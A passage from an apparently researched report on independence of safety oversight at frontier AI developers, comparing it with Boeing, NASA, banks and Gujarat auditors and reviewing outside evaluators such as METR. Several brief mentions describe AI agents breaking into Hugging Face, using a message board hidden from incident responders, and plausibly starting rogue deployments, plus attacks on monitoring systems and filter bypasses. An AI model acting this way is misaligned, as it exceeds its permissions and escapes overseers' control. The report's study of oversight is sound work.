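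A few days later Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 and taken the post in 2024, and his work included testing models for dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in a statement that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (quoted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Engadget, 2026).

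Some people connected Heidecke's exit with the Hugging Face incident, and Not For Private Gain lists his departure among the events surrounding the breach. The breach itself cannot have prompted him to leave, because news of his departure came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and ten days before the company connected them with the attack. The earlier warnings could have worried him, but Gizmodo, though critical of the turnover, points out that there is no direct evidence for a more troubling explanation of his exit.

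Other developers have had fewer public disputes of this kind, but not none:

- **Anthropic.** Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse the company of burying a result.
- **xAI.** Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left Elon Musk's AI company in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. He parted on friendly terms.
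- **Google.** The best-known exit is older. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and said that the company had acted very responsibly.

A departure over AI risk is not necessarily a criticism of the employer. Hinton left because he was deeply worried about AI, but he had no complaint about his employer's conduct.

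### Ordinary reasons for leaving

Safety staff work in the same job market as everyone else in AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that at least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, and cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August. The twelve included the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, and nobody attributes their departures to a suppressed safety finding. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source calls the wave a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, while Axios itself attributes the changes mainly to strategy. Neither explanation excludes a dispute over safety, since a company can regard someone as underperforming because their safety concerns slow its work.

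Judging whether safety staff leave unusually often requires comparing them with other staff at the same company and with safety staff elsewhere. No public figures allow a good comparison of this kind. The best-known figures are from 2025, when the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover all kinds of staff and do not include reasons for leaving.

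Still, the figures allow a rough check on Kokotajlo's estimate. If a third of OpenAI's staff leave within two years at a steady rate, about 12% would leave in eight months, or about four people in a group of 30. Kokotajlo counted around 14. Even if he was off by several people, the group was probably shrinking much faster than the company's normal turnover would explain. But OpenAI closed the Superalignment team during those months, and people often leave when their team closes, whatever the reason.

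High turnover also makes each exit less informative. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that Larkfield, the invented developer, buried a serious safety finding this year. Its head of safety has a 50% chance of resigning in a year when that happens and a 25% chance in an ordinary year. If she resigns, the outsiders' estimate should rise from 10% to only about 18%. If the chance of her resigning in an ordinary year were 5%, the same resignation should raise their estimate to about 53%.

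OpenAI is probably closer to the first case. So many of its safety leaders have left that outsiders can infer little about a hidden finding from one more resignation. The turnover itself is still a problem, because a new head of safety needs time to learn which past warnings mattered and has less standing to refuse a launch.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Four facts would help to separate an ordinary exit from one that reveals a failure of oversight.

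- **Whether the company refilled the post at the same rank.** A company that values the function usually finds a successor of similar seniority fairly soon.
- **Whether the reporting line changed.** A new line that runs through the people under review weakens the post whoever holds it.
- **Whether someone overruled a finding.** This would be the strongest evidence, and it is usually confidential.
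- **Whether the leaver could speak freely.** An open "nothing was wrong" from someone with no agreement to protect is worth far more than silence.

| Case | Post refilled? | Reporting line | Finding overruled? | What leavers have said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directors, 2023 | Yes, with directors who Campbell thought had less safety experience | Same board, mostly new members | None known; the dispute was about candour | Toner and McCauley criticised Altman publicly |
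| Superalignment leaders, 2024 | No, OpenAI closed the team | Some staff moved to other teams | None known | Leike criticised the company's priorities |
| Head of preparedness, 2025 | Yes, but the successor moved on after about five months | Governance went to the SAG; subject leads now report to Jain | None known | Candela stayed at OpenAI and described a career change |
| Head of safety systems, 2026 | By an interim head, whom OpenAI was calling "our head of safety" by August | Now under a vice president of research and safety | None known | No public allegation |

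The third column of answers, on overruled findings, is the weakest part of the case that OpenAI drove out safety staff for unwelcome results. The closest thing to an example came up in *Musk v. Altman*, where Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because the expert was responding to an assumption, his answer is evidence about good governance but doesn't show what Altman did.

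Reporting lines are better evidence than departures, because a company can't easily hide them and can rarely blame them on the person who left. Under ISO 26262, someone at I2 must not share a direct superior with the people who produced the work. If Glaese manages both the people who develop models and the people who test them for danger, OpenAI has moved its safety teams further from I2. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

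As The Next Web points out, a separate risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may get a fix made sooner. OpenAI says that its leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Jain. This arrangement might well produce safer models, but it also makes the people who assess the models less able to contradict the people who build them. A company that wants both faster fixes and assessors who are free to disagree needs a second, separate group.

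### What protects people who object?

A departure matters most for in-house oversight when it shows that someone could be pushed out for doing the job. OpenAI's safety staff have little protection from removal, since management could reassign the head of preparedness, close a team or change who the safety teams report to without an outsider's agreement. The company could settle the dispute over its firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 only by letting someone else examine the firings. Most of Anthropic's trustees have also left, although management can't dismiss them, and one went to work for the company.

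California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff at frontier AI developers who report safety concerns or violations. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

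Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. Anthropic promises something similar in its own policy. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. Neither company has published enough about the reports it receives to show whether people trust these channels.

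The law has three large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor or product engineer who discovers a problem has to rely on California's more general whistleblower rules. It protects reports to officials and colleagues but not to journalists, so it wouldn't have helped Kokotajlo speak to Fortune. And it protects people who disclose a danger or a violation, while most of the departures at OpenAI were about priorities, resources and disbanded teams.

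The tester at Larkfield got past the model's filters in 9 of 300 attempts. If she tells the attorney general that the release broke the company's framework, which requires "robust" filters, she is probably protected. But management, which chose the word "robust", can reply that blocking 97% of attempts meets that standard, and she would need to persuade an official who has never seen the test. If the chief executive dissolves her team six months later to streamline the company, she would have to prove that her report contributed to the decision. Most people in her position would probably take a job elsewhere and write a polite farewell message.

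## What happened when other industries let companies check themselves?

Regulators of aircraft, banks and factories all rely on people employed or paid by the companies they check. Aviation's record is the best documented, because two crashes of the same new airliner led to several official investigations.

### Boeing and the US aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before a manufacturer can sell it in the United States. For more than 50 years, it has let qualified employees of the manufacturers make some of the findings, because it has too few engineers to make them all. Aviation authorities in other countries do the same. Under the current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company, which appoints a unit of its own staff to judge whether designs and tests meet the FAA's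 rules.

Before ODA, each designated engineer dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, who oversaw the engineer's work. Under ODA, Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 authorised representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. He said engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

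Delegation seemed to work well for a long time. US airlines had one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were approving most of the certification work on their own aircraft. Then a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

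The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, including work on MCAS that it had first kept. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, or roughly two technical specialists for each programme.

The committee found four cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something that the FAA did not:

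- In 2013, a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- From 2015, several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic".
- In 2016, a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor changes and concluded that the design broke no requirement.
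- In 2017, a representative knew that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the fleet. The warning was not critical to safety, but the approved design included it.

In most of these cases the representatives broke no rule by keeping quiet, because the FAA didn't require them to report such concerns. Boeing and the FAA both maintained afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. This qualifies the test on who writes the criteria. Boeing's representatives applied rules written by the government, which no in-house body at a frontier AI developer does, but those rules didn't cover what turned out to matter. Only a representative who was free to raise concerns outside the company, and expected to, could have made up for that omission.

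Many representatives evidently did not feel free. In November 2016, at the height of the work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed them and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and four in five of that group had encountered it more than once. In answer to another question, 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but understanding the procedure does little to help people who are afraid to use it. Because only about a third of the representatives replied, the figures may overstate or understate the problem.

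The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in February 2021, which matters because the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report and one might discount it as partisan. The inspector general's auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that Boeing's structure did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". An earlier timeline by the same office, also covered in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), established that Boeing had not submitted documents on its changes to MCAS.

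The FAA was separate from Boeing, wrote the criteria and had the authority to approve its aircraft, so it was formally the independent assessor. But it lacked access to some of the evidence, and an international panel of aviation authorities doubted that its engineers had enough technical insight to assess what they did see. The FAA was also susceptible to pressure. In two cases, senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

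### What changed at Boeing, and what the FAA gave back

In August 2020, the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over pressure Boeing managers had put on representatives at the company's 787 factory in South Carolina (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*). In interviews between May and July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA spoke to raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). One of them said design engineers pushed "all the time". But it was unclear how many people the FAA had interviewed or how representative they were, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*.

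Boeing then reorganised the unit so that its members reported to new supervisors outside the teams whose work they checked. Congress had ordered an expert panel to review such arrangements, and the panel published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. After more than 250 interviews, the panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Unit members could still face retaliation through their salaries and their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs).

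Some of the panel's details show how hard it is to separate people within a company:

- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones.
- An engineer's company supervisor, who controlled the engineer's pay and career, took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.
- A manager could end up investigating a safety report from within their own reporting chain.
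- Boeing had no measurements to show whether its reforms were working.

The panel also heard that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. Unit members need the FAA's backing to refuse Boeing, and by these accounts they could not rely on it.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, but it is less clear whether conditions have improved for the people in the unit. The engineers' union SPEEA (2024), one side in a labour dispute, alleged that managers had retaliated against two members who insisted on re-examining earlier work on the 777 and 787, one of whom left the company. A later survey that Boeing commissioned found that, several years after the crashes, 24.1% of respondents still had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference. Aviation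 Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes this as an improvement on 2019.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back Boeing's power to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue certificates for some aircraft again from 29 September 2025, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This was a rough test of the in-house checkers, since two sets of inspectors were examining aircraft from the same factories. Funk (2026), in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*, reports that their findings were similar. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

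The test has limits, because Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would be back the following week. It also concerned whether each aircraft was built properly, whereas the MAX crashes came from a flaw in the design. As of June 2026, the FAA still hadn't completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations. One was to update the rule for approving new technology that a manufacturer adds to an old design, as Boeing did with MCAS.

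### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA, the US space agency, is a closer parallel to a frontier AI developer in that no regulator approved its Space Shuttle flights. Its own managers decided whether each one was safe enough.

The shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

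In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff who supported the shuttle programme depended largely on the programme for funding, which made it harder for them to act as independent advisers. Safety representatives attended the key meetings during the flight but went along with the analysis instead of challenging it. Nobody needed to threaten them, because the programme paid for their work and they had come to share its assumptions.

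NASA had already had a chance to fix this after the Challenger accident in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the reform faded. By 2003 the office was setting policy and giving advice while the programmes ran and paid for the safety work. NASA also had an outside watchdog, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but the panel could only give advice.

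The board recommended a technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Previously, the programme could waive requirements it was struggling to meet. NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer, but soon split it into separate lines for engineering, safety and crew health. People in these lines don't depend on the programme's budget, and they can take a disagreement up to the NASA administrator.

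The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to recommend the launch because of the risk from foam on another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why. The two men accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely.

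The objection to Griffin's decision came before the launch, from people whose budgets he had separated from the programme, and everyone knew who had taken the risk and why, though one safe flight doesn't prove he was right. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a comparable case. Like an IEC 61508 assessor, the technical authority can advise against going ahead but doesn't make the final decision. The technical authority also has power over the requirements, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks when leadership disagrees with it.

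The board also pointed to a case where in-house separation had worked. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that divides responsibility between the managers who build and run submarines, the engineers who own the technical standards, and a separate group that audits compliance. The Navy has not lost a submarine that the programme had certified. This is probably the best evidence that an organisation can check itself. But unlike an AI company, the Navy doesn't compete for customers, and its standards address a well-understood problem, whether a hull and its pipes keep out seawater.

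### Model validation in banks

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how many borrowers will default or how large their own trading losses could be. Regulators let large banks use these estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold, so a bank can save money by understating its risks. Regulators have responded by letting banks check their models in-house and supervising the people who do the checking.

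In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued guidance that the people validating a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in its approval. They wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentives, competence and influence to get the model changed. These criteria overlap with the tests for management line, resources, and access and competence, but add influence, because a validator can be independent and correct and still have no effect.

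JPMorgan Chase's internal review failed to stop a flawed risk model in 2012. That January, the bank's Chief Investment Office was exceeding its limit on potential daily losses, as estimated by its existing model. Someone in the office had developed a new model that roughly halved the estimate, and the bank's separate Model Review Group approved it at the end of the month. The new model ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look calmer than it was. The office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion that year. In its own report of January 2013, JPMorgan found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure over the limit, and so had been more willing to overlook flaws they had noticed.

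The reviewers reported to separate managers and didn't trade. That was not enough, because the business needed an answer quickly and the reviewers knew which one. Supervisors from the Comptroller's office, who worked inside the bank, didn't stop the bank from using the new model either.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks using their own risk models systematically under-reported the risk of their loans, and did so more when they had more to gain. From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank carried out about 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks. Its inspectors found thousands of shortcomings, and the corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital they need. European rules already required these banks to validate their models independently, so the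 banks' own validators had either missed the problems or failed to get them fixed.

The system eventually caught the errors. Supervisors could enter a bank, compare its model with other banks' models, and force it to hold more capital if they were dissatisfied. In-house validation probably reduced the number of bad models, and it gave the inspectors records to use. But nobody knows what share of the remaining errors would have come to light without the inspectors.

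### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which suggests that simply using outsiders is not enough. The trial is the best experimental evidence on the question.

Gujarat required factories with high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which sent its report to the state regulator. These firms would have passed a simple test of organisational independence, but each factory chose and paid its auditor and could hire a different one the following year.

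The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one for two years:

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| The fee | Whatever the two agreed, often less than a proper audit cost | Fixed, and enough to cover a proper audit |
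| Who checked the auditor | Rarely anyone | Technical staff, who repeated a random 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year for auditors whose readings matched the repeats |

The team also took its own readings at factories in both groups to compare the auditors' reports with the actual chimney emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (fine dust and soot) exceeded the legal limit, while 59% of the team's readings did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut most.

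Some firms audited factories in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. This suggests that auditors misreported under the old system mainly because factories could hire someone more accommodating, not because the auditors were incompetent or unusually dishonest.

The trial has two limits as a guide for AI. The researchers changed several things together, so the results can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and the repeated readings. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine a factory or shut it down. If nobody had been able to punish violations, the factories would have had less reason to care what the auditors found.

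Gujarat's auditors passed the separation tests for management line and criteria, because they worked for other firms and the state set the limits. They failed the tests for resources and protection from removal, as would a laboratory that Larkfield, the invented AI developer, hired to test its model.

### How far do AI developers differ?

The biggest difference is that no outside body gave AI developers permission to check themselves. Boeing's representatives worked under authority granted by the FAA, which sent its own inspectors to do the work when it lost confidence in part of the arrangement. The European Central Bank could likewise tell a bank to stop using an internal risk model. No authority has to approve a frontier model before release, so none can take over the work of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The attorneys general of California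 and Delaware come closest to having such power, but they protect the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and don't check its judgements about models.

In-house checkers at AI companies are also in a weaker position than Boeing's were. A Boeing representative who approved a bad design was failing in a duty to the FAA and could lose the designation. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who goes along with a bad release is answerable only to the company, which may well have wanted the release. That member also has no outside rule to cite when a manager asks for a favourable answer. The nearest equivalent is California's power to fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which the developer can rewrite.

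NASA's experience shows that safety staff who are separate from program managers can raise a real objection before a launch, even without an outside regulator. But this happened only after two accidents and two public inquiries, and the arrangement NASA set up after the first accident weakened over time. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause within two and a half years of making it, without an accident or inquiry.

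In another way, AI developers' assessments are harder to check than those of any of these organisations. A second inspector in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney, and a bank can compare last year's forecast of defaults with the defaults that occurred. No one can check a forecast that a model won't help cause a catastrophe until the catastrophe happens or years go by without one, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

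The tests behind such a forecast are much easier to repeat, and they don't require a visit to a factory. Suppose Larkfield's testers report getting past the filters in 9 of 300 attempts, or 3%. A separate team that Larkfield doesn't pay then makes 60 attempts, drawn at random from the same kinds of request, and gets through 6 times. The true rate is probably higher than Larkfield reported, because a 3% rate would produce 6 or more successes in 60 attempts only about 1% of the time. Larkfield's testers would also know that someone might repeat their work, and the same knowledge probably helped make the Gujarat auditors more honest.

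A new regulator would not be enough on its own. The FAA had legal powers that no AI authority has, but it still approved the MAX because it had 24 engineers to oversee all of Boeing, and because nobody was required to tell them about the pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board that its agents had been using for weeks. An outside body that relied on a developer's staff to volunteer this kind of information would probably learn of it only when everyone else did.

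## What does outside assessment add, and who does it now?

Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as an ordinary user. Only a few could test a model early or see confidential information. Most measured what models could do and paid little attention to how the companies made decisions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some evaluators work inside the companies.

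### METR's changing terms at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, after reading some internal documents, sending written questions and interviewing key employees. For its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

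*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but this record is hard to interpret because outsiders would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked.

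The terms improved on 15 October. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access much like an employee's and publishes the results of its risk assessments. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026, in French) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make them leave out confidential information, but METR may disclose the omission and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

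METR soon published unwelcome results about Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

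Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on AI doubling the pace of progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

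The public therefore learned from an outsider that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, had presumably accepted the public wording.

Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and lists what is missing as far as possible. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to be optimistic.

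METR also works with several developers, which no in-house body can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they use internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though the agents couldn't have made those deployments very robust. According to METR's *Updates*, evaluators spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in the spring and another three attacking OpenAI's in the autumn, and found new vulnerabilities both times.

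### How independent is METR?

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier developers' employees. It relies mainly on other donations, and its funders include the UK government's AI Security Institute. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models.

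Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent in any meaningful sense. The free access METR receives is worth a lot of money, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to donors who have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that they intended the money for METR. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

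Gyges wrote in September, before METR's November findings, which are some evidence that METR will embarrass Anthropic when it has reason to. But the findings don't answer the objections about removal and staff numbers. The US aviation regulator had 24 engineers overseeing Boeing and couldn't keep up, and METR has a quarter as many people at Anthropic.

### Accenture, Apollo Research and government institutes

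Anthropic has a second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to track its decisions about building and deploying models, speak to employees and report incidents. But there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it.

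Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In the Gujarat trial, auditors misreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. Anthropic's money should matter less to Accenture, because even if the firm received the full $1 billion, $200 million a year would be well under 1% of its revenue. The commercial relationship is more of a worry. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a firm that helps other businesses deploy AI might not want to announce that a leading model is dangerous.

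Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control without deeper access. OpenAI's pilot may provide some of that access, but OpenAI chose who takes part. Contracts for outside assessments are mostly confidential, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the public often can't tell who could edit the results. METR and Redwood Research disclosed far more than usual about their terms when they investigated the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI still set the scope.

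The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Taxpayers pay for them, and a developer can't replace them with more lenient testers. But the testing is voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part or limit what they see. Governments also find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists.

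The six separation tests apply to these assessors as well as to in-house bodies. The last two rows of the table add two questions that matter more for outsiders.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | UK and US government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management line | Strong: has its own leadership | Fairly strong: has its own management, but close business ties | Strong: answer to their governments |
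| Resources | Mixed: donors pay, but it uses the company's equipment and free model access | Weak: Anthropic pays | Mixed: public money, but they need the developer's models |
| Release authority | Strong: doesn't answer to those who approve releases | Strong, for the same reason | Strong, for the same reason |
| Protection from removal | Weak: Anthropic can end its access | Weak: Anthropic can end the contract | Mixed: can't be replaced, but can be refused |
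| Access and competence | Strong, but only six people | Promised access is good; the work is too new to judge | Competence good, access varies |
| Criteria | Mixed: reviews Anthropic's thresholds, but can reach its own view of the risk | Unsettled | Mixed: can design their own tests |
| Can it publish bad results? | Yes, with redactions | No agreed reporting standard | Developers often publish a summary |
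| Does a release depend on its verdict? | No | No | No |

These assessors are more independent of company management than in-house bodies and have more authority over releases, but they are no better protected from removal. Anthropic could lose METR's approval and release the model anyway, though this would harm its reputation and its standing with any customers who cared.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

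Brundage and colleagues want outside assessment to become a profession, and in January 2026 they proposed "frontier AI auditing". Independent experts with secure access to confidential information would check developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. In functional safety terms, this combines an audit with an assessment. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would gain from more demand for auditing.

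The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that emerge from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. For example, a developer may protect its public product well while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI never meant to release the most damaging model in the Hugging Face breach, so an audit of released products would not have covered it.

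The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which set how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors have to go on | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, a few internal documents and mostly the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | From early to mid-2026, with investment |
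| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks built into hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits, and METR's present access is probably closer to AAL-2. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Experts are scarcer than money, and developers worry about leaks. METR has had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole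 a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

The invented developer Larkfield illustrates what an audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, can establish. After its March release, Larkfield strengthens its filters and hires evaluators for an AAL-1 audit of its next model, due on 1 September. The evaluators have four weeks, access to two versions of the model, an organisation chart and interviews with a few staff. They make 300 attempts to get past the filters, and all fail.

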